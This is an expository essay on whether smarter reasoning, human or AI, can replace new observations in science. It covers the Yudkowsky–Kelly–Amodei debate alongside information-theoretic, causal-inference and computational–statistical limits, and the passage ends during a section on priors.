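# Whether greater intelligence can substitute for new empirical data in science

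## What is the question, and who has taken which side?

Some scientific questions can be answered by reasoning alone. Proving a theorem requires no observation of the world, and a cleverer or faster mathematician will get there sooner. But if a doctor wants to know how many patients on a new drug are still alive after ten years, and the first patients took it two years ago, nobody will have the answer for another eight years. A good statistician can forecast the number from the two years of records, from similar drugs, or from the biology of the disease. The forecast may be right, but nobody can check it until the ten years have passed.

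Most of science lies somewhere between these two cases, and the question is how far intelligence can make up for observations that nobody has yet made. Intelligence here means skill at drawing conclusions, forming hypotheses and planning, whether in people or machines, but not access to new observations. New data are observations or experimental results that did not exist before, so a new analysis of an old dataset does not count. The question matters most in data-limited fields, where progress on open problems depends mainly on observations that are slow, rare or expensive to obtain. Clinical medicine, climate science and ecology are the main examples. Much of the recent argument is about artificial intelligence, because machines that think far faster than people would speed up reasoning but not the processes that scientists need to observe, such as aging in patients.

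### Data, noise and priors

Data are records of observations, such as a blood-pressure reading, a month's rainfall, or a count of breeding birds. Nearly every measurement contains noise, which is random error that makes some readings too high and others too low. A hypothesis is a claim about the world specific enough that some possible observations would count against it.

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error, but with diminishing returns. Suppose each reading of a patient's blood pressure misses the true value by a typical error σ of 10 units, and the errors are independent. When n readings are added, the positive and negative errors partly cancel. The variance of the total (the square of its typical error) grows in proportion to n, so the typical error grows only as √n. Dividing the total by n gives an average with a typical error of σ/√n. Four readings reduce the error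 from 10 units to 5, a hundred reduce it to 1, and ten thousand reduce it to 0.1. Each tenfold gain in precision requires a hundred times as many observations, which is feasible with a blood-pressure cuff but prohibitive when each observation is a patient followed for a decade. Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that is always in the same direction. If the cuff reads 5 units too high, the average of ten thousand readings will still be about 5 units too high.

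A prior is a probability distribution describing what someone believes about a quantity before seeing the present data. It can change the conclusion drawn from those data. For example, a trial might give a positive result for 80% of drugs that work and, by chance, for 5% of drugs that do not. If one candidate drug in ten works, then among 1,000 candidates the trial will flag 80 of the 100 that work and 45 of the 900 that do not, so a drug with a positive result has a 64% chance of working. If half of all candidates work, that chance is 94%. Good prior knowledge can therefore substitute for some extra patients, but that knowledge usually comes from earlier observation.

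How people collect data matters as much as how much they collect. In an experiment, the investigator sets the variable whose effect is in question, whereas in passive observation she only records it. Suppose that people who take a certain vitamin live longer. They may also be richer, and wealth may be what lengthens their lives. This is called confounding, where a hidden common cause makes two things vary together although neither causes the other. A bigger survey would only measure the misleading association more precisely. If the investigator instead tosses a coin to decide who gets the vitamin, wealth no longer affects who takes it, so any difference in lifespan between two large groups comes from the vitamin. Medical researchers can often do this, but climate scientists have only one Earth and can't randomly assign extra carbon dioxide to some planets and not others.

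### The argument since 2008

Two essays from 2008 lay out most of the debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the dangers of AI, made his case in a story, *That Alien Message*. In a world where people as brilliant as Einstein are a thousand times as common as in ours, stars begin to flicker in a pattern. They flicker at one bit per second for about a month and a half, a little over four million bits in all, and then stop for ten years. Physicists work out that the pattern is a grid, that it probably shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and eventually, from a few more grids, how those objects move. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently, and that a far better reasoner might think of general relativity after seeing a few video frames of a falling apple.

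He accepts that a limit exists. One more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity gives no information about it. But he argues that this limit is far above anything human scientists do, and that people who hear "there is a limit" wrongly assume it must be near their own level.

The story is weak evidence because Yudkowsky decides what his physicists find. It is also an easy case, since the signal is clean and sent on purpose. It is more telling that the theorists still need new data, even though the story is meant to show how much thinking can do. In the ten years before the second grid arrives, these brilliant theorists narrow their explanations of the first grid to two leading theories but cannot choose between them. The second grid decides the matter almost at once, and a third later forces a major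 repair to the winning theory.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticized the optimists in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. He was arguing against the idea of the Singularity, in which smarter-than-human AI improves itself and then quickly solves all technical problems. He quoted a scenario in which such an AI solves protein design in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, and has working nanotechnology two days later. Kelly argued that this rests on "a confusion between intelligence and work", and he used "thinkism" to mean the belief that thinking hard enough will solve a problem.

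Kelly's examples are cancer and ageing. He argues that no intelligence could learn how the human body works just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the literature does not contain enough of the right data. The missing experiments take calendar time, since a cell's metabolism runs at its own slow pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer models can run fast, but people still have to test them at the speed of the thing modelled. Kelly expects AI to speed up science and to ask questions no human would ask, but he denies that discoveries would follow within hours or days.

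Kelly's claim about calendar time is hard to dispute, but his claim about the literature is much weaker. He asserts that the published record cannot explain ageing, without giving a way to tell whether the record lacks the answer or readers have overlooked it.

*Think Twice* (2013), a blogger's long reply to Kelly, addresses that gap. It treats how hard it is for a given mind to reach a conclusion from given data as a separate question from whether anyone can speed up experiments. On the first question, the blogger gives historical examples of people failing to combine what they already had. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight came in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, and microscopes and telescopes took most of that time to appear. The blogger also cites an experiment in which half of the respondents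 recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits of information.

The respondents could name Napoleon from 168 bits because they had seen his face many times before. Their strong prior came from a great deal of earlier data, so the case illustrates a slightly different point from the one the blogger wants to make. The balloons and lenses are better evidence that people overlook things, but they are inventions made from familiar materials, so they don't show whether anyone could have worked out an unknown fact about the human body by reasoning alone.

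The reply suggests speeding up experiments by running them faster, more efficiently and in parallel, and by choosing better which ones to run. A higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. The blogger grants that physical experiments would still be necessary to verify models, and says we do not know how hard biological immortality would be. One reader who commented on *Think Twice* thought it had missed the large gain a machine could make by combining far more existing data than any person can. Another agreed that superintelligence would be a big deal but listed areas where intelligence helps least, including particle accelerators, weather prediction and stock-market crashes, and remarked that the slowest parts of a civilisation will hold it back.

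Kelly (2017) returned to the subject in a longer essay against the idea of superhuman AI. He treated intelligence as one of several factors in progress. He also sharpened his point about simulation, arguing that a model runs faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out, and that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out the most detailed middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. He imagines "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He rejects the view that such a system would transform the world in seconds or days. He also rejects the view that real-world data and social factors already limit the pace of progress, so that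 better intelligence would add very little. Amodei reports that the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias have raised this second view as a serious concern, though he doubts that they fully hold it.

To find the ground between, he borrows from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. In the same way one can ask what an extra unit of intelligence adds to a given task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. His list of limiting or complementary factors has five entries:

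1. Speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace, and experiments often have to run in sequence, each one building on the last. A cure for cancer may have a minimum duration that no further intelligence can shorten.
2. Need for data. Particle physicists have invented many ingenious theories and lack the accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
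3. Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors compound, so an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only a little.
4. Constraints from humans. Laws, the rules for clinical trials, people's habits and the duty not to harm anyone all slow things down. Amodei offers nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked and that regulation or misplaced fear held back.
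5. Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy for each bit it erases.

Amodei writes that the shortage of data in biology is mostly one of quality. Researchers seldom have measurements that isolate one effect from the thousands of other things going on in a cell, or that come from intervening on a cause. This is again a problem of noise and confounding, and Amodei has collected protein data himself and found them noisy and full of gaps. He expects the limits to loosen as AI designs and runs experiments and invents new instruments, and he guesses that biology could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He also calls his list of limiting factors a guess, and he doesn't measure how much each one limits progress. He runs a company that sells AI. In 2026 he repeated his definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Fortune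 (2026) reported his view that such systems might arrive within one to two years.

Amodei and Kelly agree more than their tones suggest. Both use the particle accelerator as the clearest case where thinking alone is not enough, both point to the fixed pace of living cells, and both expect AI to make science faster. They differ over how much faster, and also over what kind of AI they have in mind. Kelly argues against the idea of a mind that only reads and thinks, while Amodei's system also orders materials and directs laboratories. Its achievements would not show that intelligence had replaced new data, because some of them would come from collecting new data more quickly.

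When Amodei's views were discussed online in 2026, several readers objected that nobody knows what a far greater intelligence could discover with today's data or today's capacity for experiments. Human brains differ widely even though they all run on about 20 watts, which suggested to these readers that the point of diminishing returns is far off. One asked why, in principle, anyone needs experiments once the laws of physics fit on a postcard. Others answered that the laws describe how things change, but not what exists to begin with. A mind with perfect knowledge of physics and no observations of dogs would know nothing about dogs. The objection is a fair warning against confident claims about the limits of intelligence, and equally against confident promises, because ignorance of what today's data contain is no evidence that they contain a cure.

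### Three questions under one name

Much of this disagreement persists because the parties are answering different questions. One is whether the existing data could, in principle, provide the answer. If two theories predict the same result for every collision that existing accelerators can produce, the collision data cannot distinguish them, whoever analyzes them. A reasoner could still prefer one theory for its simplicity, but that preference would come from a prior rather than the data.

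How much of what their data could teach today's scientists fail to learn is a separate question, about people and institutions. Someone could measure this, at least roughly, by searching old records for missed findings. Yudkowsky's essay and the 2013 reply's examples of balloons and lenses address this question. A field might miss nine-tenths of what its data could teach and still lack the one observation it needs, so even strong evidence of missed findings does not show that existing data contain the answer.

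Another issue, which Kelly addressed, is how long the missing observation takes. The wait for a new accelerator depends partly on money and engineering, and better planning might well shorten it. The time a cell takes to divide is harder to shorten. Measuring ten-year survival takes ten years by definition, and the only alternative is to measure something else sooner and argue that it is an adequate substitute.

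These questions are easy to confuse. Kelly's claim that no mind could explain ageing from the existing literature is about what the literature contains, but much of his support for it concerns how slowly processes in cells run. The opposite mistake is to conclude, from how badly people use evidence, that a superintelligence would not have to wait for experiments. Amodei avoids that mistake in a footnote to his most ambitious forecast, a doubling of the human lifespan. He writes that the doubling might happen within his five-to-ten-year period, but that the studies would still be too short for anyone to know it.

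## What limit do the data themselves set?

Mathematics can partly determine whether existing data could answer a question, even for a perfect reasoner. Statisticians and information theorists have proved limits that hold for every method, human or machine, because the proofs depend only on how the data arose. Some of these limits set a minimum for the remaining error. Others show that data of a certain kind do not contain the answer, however much anyone collects.

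### Counting bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Identifying one of eight equally likely hypotheses takes three bits, because each bit halves the list. In general, identifying one of N equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ N bits.

The mutual information I(θ; X) between an unknown θ and data X is the number of bits by which seeing the data reduces uncertainty about θ, averaged over the possible results. Suppose half of all patients have a certain disease, and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time. Before the test, a doctor has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a patient has it. After the test, about 0.47 bits remain on average, so the test supplies about 0.53 bits.

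Now let g be anything that someone does to the data afterwards, whether filtering, modelling or just thinking. The data-processing inequality is

I(θ; g(X)) ≤ I(θ; X)

In words, no processing of X can increase the information about θ. Computing g(X) uses only X, so someone who already has X learns nothing more about θ by also seeing g(X). Having both therefore gives exactly as much information about θ as having X. Having both also gives at least as much as having g(X) alone, so g(X) alone cannot give more than X. This holds whether g is a spreadsheet formula or a century of work by the world's best physicists, provided that the physicists use nothing else that bears on θ.

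The inequality gives a minimum number of observations. Singling out one of a billion equally likely hypotheses takes about 30 bits, because 2^30 is a little over a billion. If no observation can yield more than 0.1 bit, the reasoner needs at least about 300 of them. (A yes-or-no reading that is right 68% of the time yields slightly under 0.1 bit.) Careless planning can waste most of the observations, but even perfect planning, which gets the full 0.1 bit from each, cannot bring the number below about 300.

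Someone who stops collecting data early has to guess, and Fano's inequality limits how good the guess can be. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives several versions. In a common one, any method that picks one of N equally likely hypotheses is wrong with probability at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ N, where I is the information in the data. After 100 observations, I is at most 10 bits, so the probability of error is at least 63%. After 200 observations, it is at least 30%.

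Much of the appeal of Yudkowsky's argument comes from how small thirty bits seems beside the roughly four million in the first message of his story. The larger figure measures only the message's length. Yudkowsky accepts that bits unrelated to the question do not count, and for some questions every bit is unrelated.

### Noise

The natural way to judge an estimate of a quantity such as blood pressure is by the size of its error. Averaging 100 readings cuts a typical error of 10 units to 1, and a cleverer formula would not necessarily do better.

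If the noise follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), no formula can, so long as it is unbiased, which means that its estimates are right on average over many repetitions. This follows from the Cramér–Rao bound, which several statisticians derived independently in the 1940s. For n independent readings,

variance of the estimate ≥ 1/(n × J)

where J is the Fisher information of a single reading. J measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible readings change when the true value θ shifts a little. If a shift hardly changes which readings are likely, then readings reveal little about θ. Formally, J is the average square of the slope of log p(x; θ) as θ varies. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the slope is (x − θ)/σ². The average of (x − θ)² is σ², so J = σ²/σ⁴ = 1/σ², and the bound on the variance is σ²/n. With σ = 10 and n = 100 this equals 1, so no unbiased estimate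 has a standard error below 1 unit. The plain average already achieves that, which leaves a cleverer analyst nothing to improve.

Biased estimates can fall below the bound. An estimate that is always 120 has no variance, but it is correct only for patients whose blood pressure is 120. Useful biased estimates lean towards values that prior knowledge makes likely, so the prior knowledge acts like extra readings.

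The bound also depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose the typical error is still 10 units but the errors follow a Laplace distribution, in which most are small and a few are very large. The bound for 100 readings then falls from 1 to about 0.7. The average still has an error of 1, because the few very large errors shift it, but the median (the middle reading) comes close to 0.7. An analyst who knows the shape of the noise can therefore get the same precision from 100 readings as the average would give from 200. This gain comes from skill alone, but skill cannot reduce the error below about 0.7 with these 100 readings.

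All of this concerns random scatter. Averaging cannot remove a constant error, such as that of a cuff that always reads 5 units too high, and no cleverer method can remove it if nobody knows its size. A patient at 120 with that cuff produces the same pattern of readings as a patient at 125 with a cuff that has no offset. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Here the patient's blood pressure is not identifiable, because the readings determine only the sum of the pressure and the offset.

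### One table, two explanations

The same thing happens with cause and effect, where it is harder to notice. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,600 patients who decided for themselves whether to take a drug. Of the 800 who took it, 640 (80%) recovered, compared with 160 (20%) of the 800 who did not, so the drug looks excellent.

One possibility, the effect model, is that patients choose whether to take the drug as if by tossing a coin, and the drug raises their chance of recovery from 20% to 80%.

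In the severity model the drug does nothing. Half the patients have a mild form of the illness and half a severe form, and the hospital did not record which. Mild cases recover 87.5% of the time and severe cases 12.5%, with or without the drug. Mild patients feel well enough to ask for the new treatment, and 90% of them take it, against 10% of the severe cases. The records then arise like this:

| Illness (not recorded) | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
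|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 720 | 630 | 80 | 70 |
| Severe | 80 | 10 | 720 | 90 |
| All patients, as recorded | 800 | 640 | 800 | 160 |

The hospital has only the data in the bottom row, which match the effect model exactly. But the two models support different treatment decisions. If the hospital gave the drug to all 1,600 patients, 1,280 would recover under the effect model, while 800 would recover under the severity model, the same number as if nobody took it.

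Collecting more records of the same kind, however many, does not help show which model is true. Both models give a 40% chance that the next patient takes the drug and recovers, 10% that she takes it and does not recover, 10% that she recovers without it, and 40% that she neither takes it nor recovers. Every possible record is equally likely under both models, so by Bayes' rule it leaves the prior odds between them unchanged.

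The records do limit how many patients could recover if everyone took the drug. The 640 who took it and recovered would still recover, and the 160 who took it and did not recover would still not recover. The number of recoveries must therefore lie between 640 and 1,440, and the table alone cannot narrow that range.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted such questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest level, seeing, covers how often patients who took the drug recovered, written P(y | x). The second level, doing, covers how often patients would recover if they were all made to take the drug, written P(y | do(x)). In the severity model, P(y | x) is 80% and P(y | do(x)) is 50%. The top level, imagining, covers what would have happened to a particular patient had she acted differently. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine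 Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl argues, for example, that purely observational data cannot show what will happen if a shop doubles its price.

Observational data can even make a treatment look beneficial when giving it to everyone would do harm. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical population in which a quarter of the people are naturally resistant to a disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Doctors usually prescribe it when they see high blood pressure, which in this population appears only in resistant patients. Among those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But survival would be only 25% if everyone took it and 40% if nobody did. The doctors are prescribing well, because the drug mostly goes to people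 it helps. A health official who mistook the difference in survival for the drug's effect and gave it to everyone would cause many deaths.

Experiments can show what happens when we intervene, but they cannot always show what would have happened had we acted differently. In another of the chapter's examples, half of the treated patients in a randomised trial survive, and so do half of the untreated patients. The drug may affect nobody's survival, or it may save half of all patients and kill the other half. Both possibilities would produce the same trial results, even with unlimited patients. If a patient took the drug and died, the chance that she would have lived without it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

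The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove in the same chapter, shows that these examples are typical. It concerns structural causal models, which are lists of mechanisms that each set one variable from other variables and from unmeasured influences. The theorem assumes that no variable causes itself through a loop. If a model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over all such models, the probability that its facts at one level settle all its facts at the level above is zero.

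The result is stronger still for the step from observing to intervening. Every model has a rival that matches all the observed frequencies but predicts a different result for some intervention. If any of the variables vary together, the proof builds a rival in which a single hidden cause produces the whole pattern, much as severity does in the hospital example. If none do, the rival can include an effect that cancels out in the records. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also concludes that the distribution of observations never determines every interventional distribution.

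Bareinboim and colleagues note that this limit does not depend on computing power. More time or memory can solve a problem that is merely hard, but here "no amount of time or space for computation" is enough, and neither is any amount of data. So a superintelligence reading the hospital's table would do no better than a medical student unless it knew something that was not in the table.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, ask whether AI systems that do research could avoid physical experiments by using large sets of past observations, such as electronic health records, both to form hypotheses and to confirm them. They conclude that old records can help narrow the list of hypotheses, which makes testing cheaper, but cannot replace the tests, because records of past conditions do not reliably show what will happen under new ones.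 They allow an exception, on which much of science depends, where researchers are willing to add further assumptions.

### When adjustment recovers the effect

If the hospital had recorded severity, anyone could compare patients with equally severe cases. Among mild cases, 630 of the 720 patients who took the drug recovered (87.5%), as did 70 of the 80 who did not take it (87.5%). Among severe cases, both recovery rates are 12.5%. The records would then show that the drug does nothing.

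Statisticians call this adjustment. To find what would happen if everyone took the drug, one takes the recovery rate of drug-takers at each level of severity and weights it by how common that level is among all the patients:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the levels z

For the hospital this gives 0.875 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.5, and it gives the same for patients who did not take the drug. The original comparison was wrong because it used the mix of mild and severe cases among drug-takers, 90% of whom had mild cases, when the question was about all patients.

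The method requires the measured variables to meet what Pearl called the back-door criterion. They must block every route by which some other cause could link the treatment to the outcome, and none of them may be a consequence of the treatment. If a drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure afterwards will hide its benefit. There must also be treated and untreated patients at every level of the measured variables. If all the mild cases had taken the drug and none of the severe ones had, there would be no treated and untreated patients of equal severity to compare.

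The records cannot show whether the criterion holds. If the hospital had recorded severity but not wealth, and wealth affected both who took the drug and who recovered, the adjusted figure would be wrong and nothing in the table would reveal it. The investigator has to know, or assume, what the possible common causes are. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarizes this as "no causes in, no causes out". Finding out how often doctors' assumptions are good enough in practice requires comparison with real trials.

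Given the assumptions, cleverness does help. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a chain of four measured variables in which W affects Z, Z affects the treatment X, and X affects the outcome Y. Hidden causes link W both to X and to Y. Observational records are enough to find the effect of X on Y, though most people would conclude otherwise because adjusting for W, Z or both fails. One can adjust for W to work out what would happen if someone set Z by hand. In that imagined experiment, the hidden causes no longer connect X to Y, so the effect of X can be read from it directly.

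Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for working out causal effects from data and a diagram of causes. Other researchers later proved it complete, meaning that if an effect can be computed from the available data and a given diagram, some sequence of the rules will compute it. If no sequence does, a better mathematician will not find another way, and the only options are to learn more about the causes or to run an experiment.

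Researchers can often recover parts of the diagram from observations if they assume faithfulness, meaning that variables never appear independent by coincidence. This assumption is usually plausible, because two effects are very unlikely to cancel exactly. But it would not help the hospital, where the two models imply the same association between the same two variables.

### Measuring in the wrong place

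A very large dataset can contain no information about the question being studied. titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, makes this point against Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence watching a webcam would think of general relativity within a few frames of a falling apple. In a pitch-black room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera records hardly anything that a toy camera would miss. The extra pixels enlarge the file, but I(θ; X), the information the data carry about the question, stays at zero.

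With the lights on, an effect can still be too small to see. Newton's theory implies that two apples attract each other, and seeing them do so would be good evidence for it. titotal considers two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart. The force between them is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. If no other force acted on them, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of a nanometre because of an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Suppose each video frame locates an apple to within half a millimetre. By the σ/√n rule, averaging that error down to 1.3 nanometres would take about 150 billion frames, or more than 150 years of video at 30 frames a second.

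Even 150 years would not be enough, because the rule requires independent errors. Two apples side by side change the airflow around them, and titotal points out that the air might push them slightly together. Averaging would then give the combined effect of air and gravity, with no way to separate the two from the video, just as averaging readings from a faulty cuff cannot separate the patient's pressure from the cuff's offset. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the eighteenth century, he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate torsion balance, and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

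After twenty frames of webcam video, an observer knows that the falling apple accelerates steadily, and the twenty-first frame adds almost nothing. Steady acceleration fits Newton's gravity, but it also fits a room inside an accelerating spaceship, or a rule that the ground pulls on everything equally. To find out that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the observer would have to measure it weakening. Over a metre of height near the Earth's surface, it weakens by about 3 parts in 10 million. If it followed the cube of the distance, the figure would be about 5 parts in 10 million, and no webcam could tell the two apart. The video would also lack the evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton, which included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century that astronomers had detected through long and careful observation.

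titotal illustrates the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, and then reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so no one could have deduced either theory from the pictures.

It is unclear how much of this Yudkowsky would deny. He wrote that the machine would consider general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one. titotal takes this to mean that the machine would have evidence for the theory, but admits that Yudkowsky may only have meant that it would write the equations down. On that weaker reading Yudkowsky may well be right, since inventing a hypothesis requires very little data. But the machine would then have a long list of possible physical theories and could not use the webcam data to narrow it down.

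### What the theorems leave open

None of these results shows how close scientists come to the limits. A bound describes the best possible method, and the methods scientists use may be far worse. For example, the product of two large primes determines both of them, because only one pair of primes gives that product, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time when the numbers have a few hundred digits. Similarly, a dataset might determine the answer to a medical question even though every existing analysis has missed it.

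Processing data can help reasoners with limited ability. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) study a program that learns from examples to sort signals into two classes. With unlimited examples, it would become the ideal classifier, for which processing the signal beforehand is useless. They prove that for any finite number of examples, some processing step improves the program's accuracy. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) measures information by how much a reasoner with limited data would learn, and shows that the data-processing inequality no longer holds on this measure. It uses the example of BERT, a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. The numbers contain no information that was not in the sentence, but other programs find them much easier to use. The inequality limits what analysis can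 add to the data, but better analysis can still be useful because people may be using only a small part of what the data already contain.

The theorems also assume a fixed dataset, but a good reasoner can look for evidence outside it. If other evidence reduces a billion hypotheses to a thousand, the task needs 10 bits instead of 30, and 100 observations instead of 300. A million more readings from the faulty cuff would not reveal its offset, but one comparison with an accurate instrument would. If someone made that comparison last year and the result went unused, the reasoner can find it and needs no new data. Similarly, a chemist might know from earlier laboratory work that the hospital's drug never reaches the diseased organ, which would favour the severity model. In parts of physics and molecular biology, scientists know the mechanisms well enough to calculate what an intervention would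 do, though much of that knowledge came from past experiments.

The same inequality applies to the enlarged collection, with X now standing for every relevant record that anyone holds. Calculating the bound for a real field would require a complete list of rival hypotheses and the probability of all those records under each one. Nobody has such a list for cancer or ageing.

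## How much more could be drawn from the same data?

For many narrower problems, though, statisticians know both the information bound and how close existing methods come to it. Some methods reach it, as the plain average does for normally distributed readings. On other problems, the usual methods need many more observations than the bound requires, and a better reasoner can manage with fewer by doing more computation or using more prior knowledge.

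### Computing more to observe less

A problem has a computational–statistical trade-off when every method that finishes in a reasonable time needs more observations than some much slower method to reach the same accuracy. "Reasonable" usually means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The standard example is sparse principal component analysis. Suppose researchers measure the activity of 10,000 genes in a group of patients and want the combination of genes that accounts for most of the differences between them. Ordinary principal component analysis finds it when there are many patients, but becomes unreliable when genes far outnumber patients, because chance alone produces combinations that vary strongly in the sample. The sparse version assumes that only a few genes, say 20, contribute to the combination.

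The method that needs the fewest patients tries every possible set of 20 genes. There are about 4 × 10^61 such sets, so a computer checking a billion billion of them per second would take about 10^26 times the age of the universe. A fast method looks at each gene separately and keeps the 20 that vary most. If all genes would otherwise vary equally, the ones in the pattern vary slightly more, but when k genes share the signal equally, each shows 1/k of it. The random error in a measured variance shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of patients, so detecting an excess of size 1/k takes around k² patients. The exhaustive search uses the whole signal at once and needs a number of patients roughly proportional to k. (Both numbers also carry a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of genes, because with more genes, more false patterns can look strong by chance.) With 20 genes in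 the pattern, the fast method needs on the order of 20 times as many patients as the exhaustive search.

Chandrasekaran and Jordan (2012), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs via Convex Relaxation*, put running time and number of observations in one table for a simplified version of the problem. A large square matrix contains a block of raised values, and the analyst sees n noisy copies of the whole matrix. Their methods average the copies and then pick the closest matrix within some permitted set. The tightest set of the kind they use fits closely around the possible true patterns, but nobody knows how to search it quickly. A looser set that contains the tight one is easy to search but lets in more noise, so it requires more observations. They get the figures below for a matrix with p entries and a block about p^(1/4) entries wide. The last column applies these figures to a 10,000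 by 10,000 matrix, ignoring constant factors.

| Permitted set | Running time | Observations needed | If p = 10^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | Faster-growing than any power of p | About p^(1/4) × log p | About 1,800 |
| Loose | About p^1.5 | About p^(1/2) | 10,000 |

The loose method takes about 10^12 steps here, which a laptop can run in minutes. The gap in observations widens with size, from about fivefold here to about 36-fold for a million-by-million matrix.

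The table is better as an illustration than as evidence of a real barrier. Chandrasekaran and Jordan compare the guarantees of particular methods and do not try to prove that no faster method exists, and one does exist for their simplified problem. At this size each raised entry equals 100 while the noise is typically 1, so an analyst could find the block from a single copy by marking every entry above 50.

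The evidence for a barrier comes from the original problem, where the signal is weak. *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (2014) derives a trade-off between statistical performance and computation from a widely believed assumption of complexity theory, about the difficulty of finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a random network. Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2019), in *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA*, found that the trade-off is gradual. Their method tests every set of variables of a chosen size, and larger sets take more time but can reveal patterns that are harder to see. With 10,000 variables, a similar number of observations, and a pattern involving 500 of the variables, which is too many for the fast methods, the method can test sets of roughly 25, of which there are about 10^75, instead of all sets of 500,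 of which there are about 10^860. Both searches are infeasible in practice, but Ding and colleagues give evidence, short of a proof, that no method can do much better.

No one has overcome this barrier since. Iakovidis and Pensia (2026), in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, cut the running time for very sparse patterns from at least d⁴ steps to about d², where d is the number of variables, but the number of observations that suffices for their method still grows as k² log d. The barrier rests on conjectures, so a brilliant enough mathematician might still find a fast method that needs fewer observations. If the conjectures are true, even a superintelligence would have to choose between more patients and an infeasible amount of computing.

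*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) proves one such trade-off assuming only that P differs from NP. This is the central conjecture of complexity theory, which holds that some puzzles are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. Earlier proofs relied on the security of codes or on assumptions about how hard typical problems are. The paper constructs a family of yes-or-no rules, each tied to one such puzzle. Every useful example of a rule shows the whole puzzle and one digit of its encoded solution. A slow learner needs only a few examples because it can solve the puzzle by brute force, while a fast learner has to collect enough digits to recover the solution. For puzzles with n unknowns, about n examples are enough for a fast learner. A number growing only as log n is too few for any fast learner, and under a stronger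 assumption even a small fixed fraction of n is too few.

The construction is artificial, and its result doesn't directly apply to gene activity or any other laboratory data. But it shows that the extra observations give the fast learner an answer it could have worked out without them, given enough time.

More computation can replace data only down to the information bound, the number of observations below which no method works, however long it runs. Even the learner with unlimited time in the puzzle family must see a useful example before it knows which puzzle to solve. Chandrasekaran and Jordan found that the saving in data is sometimes small. When the task is to clean up a noisy matrix of plus and minus ones, the fastest of their three methods needs only a constant factor more observations than the one that is too slow for anyone to run. They advise people with plenty of data to collect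 a little more and compute a lot less. A doctor studying a rare disease would want to do the reverse, but on a problem like this one, the extra computation would only slightly reduce the number of patients she needed.

### What a prior is worth in patients

Prior knowledge can also stand in for observations, and in the simplest case there is an exact rate of exchange. Suppose each patient's response to a drug scatters around the average effect with variance s², and before the trial the analyst's belief about that average is a normal distribution with mean m and variance t². Statisticians measure precision as one divided by the variance, and precisions from independent sources add. One patient contributes 1/s² and the prior contributes 1/t², so the prior is worth

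n₀ = s²/t²

patients. The best estimate after n real patients with average response x̄ treats the prior as n₀ extra patients who all responded by exactly m:

estimate = (n × x̄ + n₀ × m) / (n + n₀)

If s is 10 units and t is 2, the prior provides as much information as 100/4 = 25 patients. A trial of 75 real patients then has an effective sample size of 100, and the typical error falls from about 1.15 units to 1.

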